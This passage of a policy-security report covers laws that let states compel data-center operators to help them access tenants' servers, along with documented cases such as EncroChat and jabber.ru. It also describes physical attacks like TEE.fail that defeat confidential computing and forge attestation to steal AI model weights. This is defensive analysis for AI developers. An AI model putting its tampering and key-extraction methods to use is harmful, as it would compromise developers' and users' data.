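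A minister decides whether to issue such a warrant to an intelligence service, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision. In urgent cases the approval can come up to three working days later. Telling a customer about the warrant without permission can bring five years in prison.

To enter the building, the service could use an older law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which provides that "no entry on or interference with property" is unlawful if a minister's warrant authorizes it. A judicial commissioner doesn't have to approve that warrant beforehand. The warrant need only help a service carry out its functions, even if it doesn't involve obtaining information, so altering a tenant's machine to make it malfunction would fit the 1994 act better than the 2016 one.

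In 2021 the High Court limited the older power by holding that a warrant must be specific enough to show which property it covers. The campaign group Privacy International had objected to warrants that covered whole classes of property. Under the ruling, a minister who wanted to reach a foreign developer's machines should therefore have to identify them in some way and couldn't authorize interference with servers in London in general.

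Before any warrant is issued, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, use a technical capability notice to require an operator to maintain the means to help later. The notice can include "obligations relating to apparatus" that the operator owns or operates and the removal of encryption that it applied itself. The removal duty does not cover encryption applied by a tenant who keeps the keys.

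An operator can ask the minister to review a notice. During the review, amendments passed in 2024 bar the operator from making changes that would reduce its existing ability to assist. The amendments also let the minister order a company to report such changes in advance. A British cloud company that planned to introduce confidential computing might therefore have to tell the Home Office before telling its customers.

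Apple is the best-known company to fight a notice. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had ordered it to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, refused the government's request to keep the existence of Apple's challenge secret. A regional data-center company would have far less money and publicity behind it than Apple had.

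### Australia's list of acts

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 specifies what an agency can ask a technology company to do. The list includes "installing, maintaining, testing or using software or equipment", "facilitating or assisting access to" facilities and data-processing devices, and concealing that something has been done covertly. A data-center operator could be asked to open a rack, install a part and keep it out of the maintenance log.

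The act creates three instruments. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a provider to use abilities it already has, and the head of ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, can issue one. A technical capability notice can make the provider build a new ability, and the attorney general can issue one only with the communications minister's agreement. None of the three requires a judge's approval. They apply to companies that provide electronic services to users in Australia and to many of the suppliers that support those services.

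The act forbids any notice that would make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection. It defines this as a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology", and excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. A backdoor in every server the operator owns would be systemic, but a device in one tenant's server might not be.

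A further clause gives the tenant some help by forbidding even a selective weakness if it is likely to endanger information that someone else holds. The developer could argue that a compromised AI server endangers everyone who uses it, but only if it knew about the notice. The rule on concealment doesn't extend to false or misleading statements. A notice can therefore require the operator to hide the work but shouldn't require it to lie when the tenant asks, and a sudden refusal to answer would give the tenant good reason to suspect a notice.

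A notice can't replace a warrant where the agency would otherwise need one, but it can require help in carrying out a warrant. The attorney general, not a court, issues ASIO's computer access warrants. These warrants can authorize entering premises and altering data on the target computer where necessary to get access. A company that ignores a notice faces a penalty of about A$10 million at 2018 values, and disclosing a notice can bring five years in prison.

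### Germany's new power of secret entry

On November 13, 2026, the German parliament passed what the government called the largest reform of intelligence law in the country's history. The bill strengthens both the foreign service, the BND, and the domestic service, the BfV (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). A German law takes effect only after the president signs it and the government publishes it. Part of the package responds to the Constitutional Court, which had given the BND until the end of 2026 to correct its rules on collecting communications between Germany and other countries.

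Before the reform, German law already required telecom providers, "on order", to let the services monitor and record communications. Berliner Zeitung's *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI auswerten und Wohnungen betreten* lists secret entry into homes and business premises ("Wohnungen und Geschäftsräumen"), under narrow conditions and with prior approval, among the powers the new law gives both services. The ordinary meaning of "business premises" includes data centers.

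The services can use this power only for certain purposes. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) gives reading data from a device and disabling weapons as examples of what BfV officers might do after entering a home. According to Rath's *Geheimdienstreform* (2026), the cabinet's August version allowed officers to plant a bug or spyware in the home but not to search it. The permitted act is therefore close to what a foreign tenant of a data center fears. But getting past a data center's guards and cameras in secret would be much harder than getting into an apartment, so the officers would probably still want the operator's help.

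The reform is also unusually explicit about powers to alter data and systems. In response to particular threats, the BfV may redirect data streams during cyberattacks and delete or falsify data stored for threatening purposes. The services can also disable servers that state-backed hackers use. China's intelligence, cybersecurity and counterespionage laws don't explicitly grant such powers. A commercial AI model wouldn't normally qualify as a threat, but a rented machine that hackers had taken over might, and other customers' work could be running on it.

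The Independent Control Council must approve the most intrusive measures beforehand, and the Federal Administrative Court handles approval for some surveillance of homes. In an emergency the services can start first, but the order lapses if approval doesn't follow. Clara Bünger, a Left Party legislator, objected that agents would enter homes without a judge having seen the plan. The council isn't a court, but under the 2021 law that created it, former federal judges make its approval decisions, so whether she is right depends on whether they count as judges.

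Bitkom (2026), the technology industry's main German association, had more practical complaints. It asked for clear definitions and for a "subsidiarity and cooperation principle" when the services access IT infrastructure. Presumably this would require the services to approach the company responsible for the data, or ask for cooperation, before accessing a system themselves. Bitkom also wanted fairer penalty procedures and a realistic estimate of compliance costs. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil-rights group, examined the draft's provisions on passing IT vulnerabilities to the BND, a subject that also worries critics of China's vulnerability rules. A Berliner Zeitung headline quotes a prediction that the reform is certain to end up before the Constitutional Court.

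### Officials approve the orders in India

Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order the interception, monitoring or decryption of information in any computer. The grounds include national security, friendly relations with other states and the investigation of any offense. Any "person in-charge of the computer resource" must then "extend all facilities and technical assistance" to the agency, including to "provide access to or secure access to" the machine. This covers a data-center operator whether or not it counts as a telecom company. It probably also covers a tenant that runs its own servers, if the agency can find someone to serve with the order.

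Rules that India issued in 2009 give the decision to the home secretary, the senior civil servant in the home ministry, or to the equivalent official in a state. In an emergency, a senior officer of the agency can act first and get approval within seven working days. An order lasts up to 60 days, and officials can renew it for a total of up to 180 days. The operator must keep the order confidential, and has to decrypt information only if it encrypted the information itself or controls the key.

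A committee of officials reviews the orders afterwards and must meet at least every two months. In 2018 a government-appointed committee led by B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, estimated that the reviewers would have 15,000 to 18,000 interception orders to consider at each meeting. Most of these were presumably for telephones, but the reviewers could not seriously consider that many orders of any kind.

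Section 69 also has the harshest penalty for refusal among the five countries. A person who fails to assist can go to prison for up to seven years. China's intelligence law allows 15 days' detention for obstruction that doesn't amount to a crime.

### Answers to the six questions

The table covers the powers that matter most to a data center. Each country has others.

| | United States | Britain | Australia | Germany | India |
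|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law bind? | Communications and cloud providers, and since 2024 others with access to their equipment | Telecom operators, broadly defined | Providers of electronic services and many of their suppliers | Telecom providers; some other companies must supply information | Anyone in charge of a computer |
| What can it require? | "Facilities, or assistance" for collection; help with secret searches | Practicable steps to carry out a warrant; standing technical abilities | Access, installation and concealment | Help with interception; the services may also enter secretly | Access, decryption and technical help |
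| Who authorizes it? | Two officials, within limits a court sets; a judge for searches | A minister and a judicial commissioner; a minister alone for entry | The head of ASIO or the attorney general | The Independent Control Council or, for some home surveillance, a court | A senior civil servant |
| Is it secret? | Yes | Yes; up to 5 years in prison for disclosure | Yes; up to 5 years in prison for disclosure | Yes | Yes |
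| What does refusal cost? | Contempt of court, after a court order | An injunction, then contempt | A civil penalty of about A$10 million for a company at 2018 values | Fines | Up to 7 years in prison |
| Who can challenge it? | The operator, in the surveillance court | The operator can seek review of a notice; anyone can complain to a tribunal | The operator, in court on legal grounds | The operator, mostly on its own rights | The operator, by petition to a high court |

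### Are these laws equivalent to China's and Russia's?

When Western governments criticized China's intelligence law, Chinese officials answered that other countries, including the Five Eyes intelligence allies, also require companies to cooperate. They were right about compulsion and secrecy. All five countries covered in this section can order an operator to help and forbid it to tell its customers. Some of their laws also describe physical tampering more plainly than China's does. For example, an Australian notice can explicitly require the installation of equipment.

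The comparison with China is much weaker on independent approval. In the United States a judge decides whether to allow a secret search, and in Britain a serving or former judge must approve a hacking warrant. China's laws provide for neither. Under section 702, however, the US court approves a program rather than each target, which is a weaker safeguard. In Australia and India the approval comes from inside the government, as it does in China. On paper, Russia has a stronger safeguard than Australia or India, because interception there normally needs a judge's permission. But under SORM the operator doesn't see that permission, whereas operators in Australia and India at least receive a document.

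A written order gives the operator's lawyers specific terms to contest. The American company that won in 2022 could show a court the statute and the directive it had received, and the government had to ask Congress to change the statute. Chinese data-center operators have no equivalent procedure, and Russian operators usually don't know what they would be challenging. The American company's victory lasted about two years, however, until Congress adopted a wider definition than the one the company had defeated.

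Published statistics separate the countries less clearly. The United States releases yearly totals of section 702 targets, Britain's commissioners count warrants, and a parliamentary panel reports on the German services. Australia publishes figures for the police but not for ASIO, and India publishes no regular count of section 69 orders. Russia has also published some figures. The Zakharov judgment quotes court statistics showing that judges granted nearly all interception requests.

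Official totals can also be wrong. According to *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, a court found in an unpublished 2026 ruling that American agencies had searched for Americans' data through filtering tools without logging the searches, and it objected to the practice. If so, the official count of searches was too low. None of these countries publishes how often its services have made a data center open a tenant's server, which is the number an AI developer would want.

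The claim of equivalence fails for the United States, Britain and Germany, where someone outside the intelligence service can block the most intrusive measures in advance and sometimes does. The claim is harder to reject for India, which combines a broad duty with approval by officials and long prison terms. Australia falls in between, because its statute sets real limits but relies on ministers and the head of ASIO to apply them.

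### What a foreign tenant gets

Most of these safeguards protect the operator or the country's own residents. The warrant that American reformers want would cover searches for Americans' messages, and nobody in the renewal debate proposed one for a Canadian or Indian company's data. Section 702 exists to target foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches didn't apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign company with servers in Virginia has a better claim because the property is on American soil, but under that precedent it may still not be protected.

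Since 2022 the United States has let people from approved countries, including those in the European Union, complain to a special review court about surveillance of their personal data. The procedure is for individuals, so it does little for a company worried about its model weights. A complainant doesn't learn whether the agencies collected anything. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that Chinese AI companies prefer data centers in Southeast Asia to American ones, which is plausible partly because of these limits.

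German law formally gives foreigners more protection. In 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the BND must respect the privacy of communications even when it spies on foreigners abroad. But companies from outside the European Union generally can't invoke Germany's basic rights. In 2018 the court rejected a complaint by the American law firm Jones Day for that reason. Prosecutors had searched the firm's Munich office for Volkswagen's files.

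DE-CIX, which runs a large internet exchange in Frankfurt, sued in 2016 over orders to let the BND copy its traffic. In May 2018 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company couldn't rely on the communications privacy of the people whose traffic it carried. If an American developer rented servers in Frankfurt, the German operator might not be able to assert the developer's constitutional rights, and the developer might not have any.

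## Recorded cases of states reaching equipment through or around the operator

Five cases since 2003 give some idea of how secret access to equipment works. In two of them, at AT&T in San Francisco and at the French host OVH, the operator helped or obeyed an order. In a third, involving two companies that hosted a Russian messaging service in Germany, nobody has proved what the operators did. The other two, hardware opened during shipping and a wiretap inside Vodafone Greece, happened without the operator's knowledge.

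### AT&T's locked room in San Francisco

In 2003 the American telecom company AT&T set up a locked room, 641A, for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. The room was on the sixth floor of a building AT&T used on Folsom Street. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, worked one floor above with the fiber-optic cables that carried internet traffic. AT&T had fitted some of those cables with splitters, which divided the light so that an identical signal also traveled down a second cable to room 641A.

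A splitter doesn't interrupt the original signal, so AT&T's customers had no way to notice it. The room's equipment included a Narus STA 6400, a computer that could analyze tens of thousands of communications per second, according to an expert cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Government Executive's *Telecom giant pulled into domestic eavesdropping controversy* (2006) reports that, according to Klein, the splitters also covered links between AT&T and other networks. The NSA could therefore have collected the traffic of people who weren't AT&T customers.

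AT&T's managers knew about the room but kept the company's ordinary technicians out. President George W. Bush had authorized the NSA to intercept such traffic without approval from the surveillance court. Congress didn't pass Section 702 until 2008, in an act that also shielded companies from lawsuits over their earlier help, and EFF's class action against AT&T ended without a ruling on whether the room was legal.

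The public learned of the room from Klein. Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) describes him walking into EFF's office in January 2006, after retiring. He brought internal AT&T documents, and J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the American telecom regulator, supported his interpretation of them. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* summarizes their testimony as showing that the equipment was well suited to large-scale surveillance.

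This is strong evidence that AT&T copied traffic into the room, but weaker evidence of what the NSA did with it. Klein could see where the cables went but not what the machines in the room kept, so he couldn't confirm Boing Boing's claim that the agency got a copy of every byte passing through the building.

### EncroChat's servers at OVH

EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and criminal groups used them heavily. The company ran its service from an OVH data center in Roubaix, in northern France, on virtual machines, which are separate software-based computers that share the same hardware. OVH operated the data center and EncroChat rented from it, much as an AI developer might rent servers abroad.

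*The Case of Encrochat* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the police operation from eight French warrants, court cases in Britain and Germany, and old internet records. In December 2018 a French court authorized the police to copy EncroChat's machines. They did so in January and October 2019, apparently without EncroChat noticing either time.

Encryption protected most of the copied disks. But the police also got some unencrypted machines, including Tang servers, which help other machines unlock their disks. With technical help from Europol, the EU's police agency, the police recovered the password "theskeletonkey". Albrecht and colleagues later found that it could be cracked in a hundredth of a second with a common password list. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it encrypted its weights but kept the machine that unlocks them in the same data center.

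On January 30, 2020, a judge authorized the police to install a "computer data capture device" on EncroChat's server at OVH. Later orders extended the authorization to the phones that connected to the server, barred OVH from interfering, and required it to redirect EncroChat's traffic to police equipment. On April 1, the police put malware into the servers that sent software updates to the phones.

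The malware first copied the data stored on each phone, including messages, notes and passwords. It then forwarded new messages to the police in readable form, leaving the encryption between users untouched. It infected at least 20,000 phones. EncroChat had distributed more than 66,000 phones in 122 countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning France* (2024).

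With the operator's compelled help, the police changed what a tenant's servers sent out, and the servers then infected the tenant's customers. Albrecht and colleagues do not describe any part being added to the hardware. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to altering an AI model on a rented server so that its users get different answers.

OVH knew about the operation because it had court orders to obey, but EncroChat was not told. In May, after customers complained that they could no longer wipe their phones remotely, EncroChat investigated and found the malware. It sent out a fix, but the malware returned almost immediately. On June 12 EncroChat shut down and told its customers to throw their phones away. It estimated in its warning that the compromise had lasted about 30 minutes, although the police had been collecting data for ten weeks.

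Salomé Lannier's *EncroChat*, a history of the litigation, explains that French law allows a judge to authorize the secret capture of computer data and, if necessary, entry into premises to install the tools for it. At the stage the EncroChat investigation had reached, an authorization could last a month. The police received theirs in January but started collecting data in April, and France's highest criminal court later held that the month began only when the capture started working.

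Defense lawyers also objected to the order that made OVH reroute traffic, arguing that the law permitted a device for capturing data but not changes to a company's network, according to Computer Weekly's *Secrecy around EncroChat cryptophone hack breaches French constitution court hears*. The Cour de cassation rejected this argument in *Pourvoi n° 21-85.763* (2022), holding that blocking and redirecting data were lawful because they were necessary steps before capturing it. So even in a country with real courts, a power to collect data may include a power to interfere with the system that holds it. China's and Russia's laws don't mention altering a customer's server, but that omission should give a tenant little reassurance.

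This case has the strongest evidence of the five because the police wanted to use the messages in court. A 2023 count recorded 6,558 arrests. But France classified parts of the method as a national defense secret, so defendants couldn't fully check how the police had obtained the messages. France's Constitutional Council upheld that secrecy in 2022. Outside researchers are still working out the details, and Albrecht, Park and colleagues (2026) give what they call the most detailed public account so far in *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack*.

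In their earlier work in 2024, the researchers couldn't tell whether the police had obtained the secret key that EncroChat used to sign its software. The question matters to any company that sends software to its users. Android phones reject an update to an app unless the sender signs it with the same key as the installed version. If the police had EncroChat's key, this check would not have protected the phones.

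### An expired certificate at jabber.ru

Jabber.ru is a Russian messaging service founded in 2000. Its administrators moved its servers to Germany to avoid surveillance in Russia, according to The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*. They rented one physical server from the German company Hetzner and two virtual servers in Germany from Linode, which belongs to the American company Akamai.

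On October 16, 2023, an administrator connected to jabber.ru and got a warning that its certificate had expired. A certificate is a file that proves to a user's software that it has reached the right server. The certificates on the service's own servers were all still valid.

*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) attributes the expired certificate to someone intercepting the servers' traffic. ValdikSS, a pseudonymous researcher who helped with the investigation, concluded that the interceptor had placed a machine in front of the servers on each hosting company's network. The machine accepted users' encrypted connections, decrypted them and passed them on. To impersonate jabber.ru, the interceptor had obtained certificates for that domain from Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically checks whether an applicant controls a domain. Anyone who controls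 the traffic to a server can pass such a check.

The interceptor could read messages, download users' stored history and send messages in their names. The investigators confirmed interception from July 21 to October 19, and the first suspicious certificate dated from April 18. They found no sign that anyone had broken into the servers. On July 18, at about the time someone obtained new certificates, the Hetzner server lost its network link for 19 seconds. This would fit a technician unplugging a cable to insert a device, though a change to the network equipment could also cause it.

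ValdikSS believes that German police forced both companies to set up the interception. This is plausible because two unrelated companies had apparently reconfigured their networks for the same customer, while about 20 similar services showed no sign of the same interception. He thinks it much less likely that someone hacked both companies' internal networks. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, an independent analysis, also names the German state as a suspect but suggests that the companies might have cooperated voluntarily with someone else. *On the jabber.ru MITM attack*, by another messaging project, Snikket, says it isn't clear who did it or why.

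No one has published an order for the interception. The Record contacted Hetzner, Linode and the BfV but received no reply from the companies or the German government before it published. If German officials had served an order, the companies probably couldn't have said so. There is very good technical evidence that someone intercepted the traffic, but only circumstantial evidence that a state ordered it.

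An AI developer could block this kind of interception between its own machines, as it could with Kazakhstan's certificate. But people who use its model through a website would be exposed even without installing anything, because browsers usually trust any certificate signed by a recognized issuer. The false certificates for jabber.ru appeared in a public log as soon as Let's Encrypt issued them, but the administrators weren't watching the log.

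### Hardware the NSA opened in transit

An agency that can intercept a server before delivery doesn't need the operator's help. In a 2010 internal report, an NSA manager described how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets. Staff took them to a secret location, added implants, repacked them and sent them on. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the report, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in *No Place to Hide* (2014). Photographs with the report show people opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment.

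The report mentioned that an implant in equipment bound for Syria's state telecom company first contacted the NSA after several months. An operator that tested its new equipment for a week would have found no suspicious traffic from such an implant. Cisco said it had played no part in the interceptions, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The pages Greenwald published cite no court order.

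This is the only one of the five cases in which agents definitely altered hardware by hand. In December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel had published a 2008 NSA catalog that included implants for ordinary Dell and HP servers. Installing one of the Dell implants involved taking the motherboard out of its case.

The account comes from the NSA's own files, so it is good evidence that the practice existed, but it doesn't show how many shipments the agency opened or whether it still does this. A host state wouldn't need the NSA's reach to do the same. Servers for a new AI data center have to pass through its customs, where it could alter them before the tenant had installed any cameras.

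### Vodafone Greece and the misuse of built-in access

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, a mobile operator, installed a software upgrade on telephone switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. The upgrade included lawful interception functions, which let the switches copy calls for the police. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate program that manages such wiretaps and keeps a record of them, so its staff lacked the normal tool for seeing whether the switches had tapped a call.

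*The Athens Affair* (2007), by the Greek computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs what happened next. In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, intruders planted a program in the switches. It used the interception functions to send copies of calls to a set of prepaid mobile phones, and it hid itself from the checks Vodafone's engineers normally ran. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including that of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis.

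In January 2005 the intruders updated their program and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone reported the fault to Ericsson, whose engineers spent weeks looking for the cause and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed within days. This ended the wiretap but alerted the intruders, who switched off the receiving phones before investigators could trace them. By the time officials wanted to know who had visited the exchanges, Vodafone had discarded the visitors' books under its usual retention policy. The government made the case public in February 2006.

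The wiretap had no legal basis. There is strong evidence of how it worked, because Ericsson recovered the software, but weaker evidence of who did it. Greek investigators linked some of the receiving phones to the American embassy, and in 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer, though no court has established who was responsible.

The host state was itself the victim here. States require this access for the police, but anyone else who can switch it on can use it too. In 2024, hackers whom the US government linked to China broke into several American telecom networks and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The lack of interception logs in Russia's SORM would help such an intruder, as would installation plans like those in the Nokia files.

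A tenant in a country with permanent interception equipment should therefore consider who else might get into it. Even if the host government is friendly and its officers are honest, a third state could be using their equipment.

### Law, duration and discovery

EncroChat is the only case with published court orders. The AT&T room operated under a presidential authorization that bypassed the court, and the basis for the interception of jabber.ru is unknown. The NSA opened shipments without any publicly known court order, and the Greek wiretap was a crime. A stricter access law in the host state would have made no difference in the NSA and Greek cases. It might have mattered at AT&T, which could have asked for an order before installing the splitters.

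The access usually lasted months. Investigators confirmed 90 days of interception at jabber.ru and suspect it lasted six months. The Greek wiretap ran for about seven months. French police collected messages from EncroChat's phones for ten weeks, but they had first copied its servers more than a year earlier. AT&T's room had existed for about three years when Klein approached EFF, and the shipping operation became public about four years after the date of the report describing it. By comparison, copying a model's weights could take days or less.

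No operator in the five cases told its tenants or customers. Two cases became public because insiders decided to talk, and both involved American agencies. The other three were discovered because a certificate expired, text messages failed to arrive, or a phone wouldn't wipe itself. In two of these, a tenant or its customers noticed the problem. In the third, in Greece, the operator noticed a fault but needed its supplier to find the cause.

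Routine security checks found none of them. An AI developer would have a similar chance of noticing tampering that caused a fault, if it investigated odd failures instead of accepting the operator's explanation. It might have nothing to investigate if a device only listened and caused no faults.

### What the public record leaves out

These cases overrepresent operations that failed or leaked, because careful ones are less likely to become public. If the jabber.ru interceptor had renewed one certificate on time, it might still be intercepting the service's traffic in Germany. The average length of access in these cases may therefore be shorter than the true average, and the rate of discovery is certainly higher than the true rate.

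The public record also overrepresents police work. Police need evidence that a court will accept, so the French gendarmes in the EncroChat operation had to produce warrants and defend them before judges. An intelligence service that stole model weights would have no reason to bring them to court. Computer Weekly has reported that France's domestic intelligence service also had a role in the operation, but the public knows much less about that role than about the gendarmes' warrants.

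None of the buildings was in China, Russia or the Gulf, but this does not show that Western states reach equipment this way more often. The American and European cases became public through lawsuits, newspapers, whistleblowers and researchers who could publish their findings without much fear of prison. A Chinese technician in Klein's position could be detained for describing what he saw.

Most of the cases concern communications, and only EncroChat and jabber.ru involved servers that a tenant had rented in a data center. None involved a server running AI, and neither Shah and Feldman nor ODNI cites such a case in their warnings. Secrecy duties may partly explain why no such case appears here.

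One widely publicized claim of tampering with server hardware remains unresolved. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it in unusual detail. American and British officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and Bloomberg didn't produce any of the boards.

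## What an agent with physical access can do to an AI server

No state is publicly known to have tampered with a server that ran AI, so the best evidence of what is possible comes from researchers who attacked their own machines. In 2025, two groups got past the memory encryption in Intel and AMD server processors with homemade circuit boards, the cheapest of which cost less than 50 euros. All of their attacks required someone to open the server, which an operator under a state's order can arrange without a break-in.

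### What the operator's help adds

An agent with the operator's help can ask a technician which rack is the developer's and come during scheduled maintenance, whereas a burglar has to find the right machine and get out before a guard comes. If the agent's work interrupts the server, the operator can tell the developer that a memory module failed. The operator also runs the building's cameras and keeps the entry log, so it can delete the footage or record the visitor as a contractor.

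Repeat visits may matter more than any of this. The French police copied EncroChat's servers twice in 2019 before changing anything on them in 2020. Someone planning to tamper with hardware could note the exact model of the server and its memory on a first visit, practice on an identical machine elsewhere, and come back with a part that fits.

The operator may also control the software underneath the tenant's. On a rented server, it usually runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. TEE.fail, the most recent of the 2025 attacks, also requires the attacker to compromise the kernel, the core of the machine's operating system, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An intruder would have to do that separately, but a company that rents out servers already controls the kernel. In colocation,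 the tenant installs its own system, so an agent with physical access would still have to get past the tenant's software.

### Disks, management ports and spare parts

Taking a drive requires the least access. A technician can slide a drive out of many servers while the machine is running, although copying several terabytes and putting the drive back can take an hour or more. If the developer encrypted the drive and keeps the key abroad, the agent can't read the copy. But the agent can keep the copy indefinitely and look for the key in the server's memory, where the key has to be whenever the machine is using the drive.

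A management port gives an agent more control. Most servers contain a small separate computer that technicians use to restart the machine, watch its screen or update its firmware, even when the main system is off. An agent can use it without opening the case if he has a cable and a password, or just the operator's login. What he can read depends on whether the tenant uses confidential computing. According to ACM Queue, on a system with Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that does most AI computing, the hypervisor can read all of the system's memory and the GPU's without this protection, but can read neither the tenant's virtual machine nor the GPU's memory when it is on.

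The management channel can also change the H100's protection mode, and the change takes effect at the next reset. One of the modes is for developers, and the GPU's attestation report shows when it is on. A tenant should therefore catch a switch to that mode if it demands attestation after every restart, before it releases any keys, but not if it checked only once, when it first rented the server. Attestation can't stop the operator from turning the machine off.

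Replacing a part usually means shutting the server down, opening it and having a matching spare, so it's hard to do without a maintenance pretext. Attestation detects replacement of the main chips fairly well. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that each GPU has an identity key fused into it and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A counterfeit GPU would fail the tenant's check. A genuine substitute would pass, but a tenant with a list of its own chips could see that the identity had changed.

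Attestation does little to verify the rest of the board, because ordinary memory modules, cables and power supplies have no keys to sign with. *SecDDR* proposes putting keys in each memory module so that the processor can recognize a substitute. Without such a check, the processor has to rely on the data a module supplies about itself. In 2024, the BadRAM attack exploited this to break AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, SecurityWeek reports. Intel and AMD have since added software checks against it.

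A 2026 project led by the University of Birmingham showed that attackers can sometimes tamper with memory without physical access. The university's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* describes an attack on PCs whose memory configuration chips accept changes from software. The memory maker Corsair responded with a tool that locks those chips on its own modules. The work concerned Windows PCs, so it doesn't show that AI servers have the same weakness.

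Fitting a memory interposer takes about the same access as replacing a memory module. The agent shuts the machine down, removes a module, and puts it back with the interposer, a small board, between it and the slot. Some attacks also require the agent to connect a measuring instrument. Disk encryption doesn't protect the data passing through the board, because that data has already left the disk. The server's signed attestation doesn't reveal the board either, because the processor and firmware it describes are still genuine. The only remaining obstacle is the processor's encryption of its own memory, which researchers attacked in 2025.

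### Why encrypted memory can still leak

Because confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory, a probe on the wires sees only ciphertext. But current server chips encrypt the same data in the same way every time. The ciphertext C depends on a secret key K, the memory address A and the data P:

C = E(K, A, P)

The encryption key stays the same while the machine runs, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times.

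Suppose a program stores either a 0 or a 1 at the same address at each step of a secret calculation. An observer can't read the values, but he can see that the third ciphertext matches the first. If he can also get the program to handle values he already knows, he can build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value. Sakurai identifies this predictable encryption as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

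Intel's older PC chips avoided the problem by mixing in a value that changed with every write, and they also detected changes to the contents of memory. This tracking slowed the machine, and the design protected at most 512 megabytes. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the researchers behind the attack, Intel dropped this design for servers to protect up to a terabyte.

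### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

The three attacks broke Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of plug-in server memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Mostly the WireTap team |
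| Processors | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD servers | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Intel 5th-generation Xeon; AMD Zen 5 |
| Products broken | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Redirects access to memory | Listens | Listens |
| Main result | Reading and writing protected SGX memory | An Intel attestation key | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from a program on AMD |

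Battering RAM uses a circuit board to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker's program can reach data that the processor is supposed to protect. KU Leuven says an attacker might get to the server through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and claims that the attack leaves no trace. Reading the data may leave none, but installing the board requires shutting down the server, and anyone who opened the case could find it.

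The other two attacks only read data, without altering it. A similar attack in 2019, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, needed equipment worth about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues carried out theirs with secondhand instruments, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An intelligence service can afford either, but the cheaper method matters because it shows that the work doesn't need a specialized laboratory, so an agent might plausibly do it in a back room of the data center.

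TEE.fail was the more serious result for current AI servers because most of them use DDR5 memory. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for these protections and the researchers could watch only one, so they used their control of the kernel to steer the data they wanted onto that module. They extracted the attestation key after watching the processor sign a single statement. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's checks rated it as trusted.

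According to the news report quoted on Schneier's site, the attack takes three minutes. That figure presumably excludes the time needed to find the server, shut it down, install the board and restart it.

AMD's Zen 5 processors have a newer defense that stops the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's ciphertext. It doesn't stop a probe on the wires from reading it, and Chuang and colleagues used such a probe to recover signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They didn't report extracting AMD's own attestation key, so their AMD result is narrower than their Intel result.

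### Forged attestation and Nvidia's GPUs

Someone with an attestation key can sign a statement for an unprotected machine. In the running example, the developer would accept the statement and release the key to its weights, and the operator could then read the weights on an ordinary server.

A state could buy a machine of the same type as the developer's server, extract that machine's attestation key at leisure, and have the operator run the developer's job on unprotected hardware. If the developer accepted only chips on its own list, the agent would have to attack a machine containing one of those chips, and would need the operator to find and open it.

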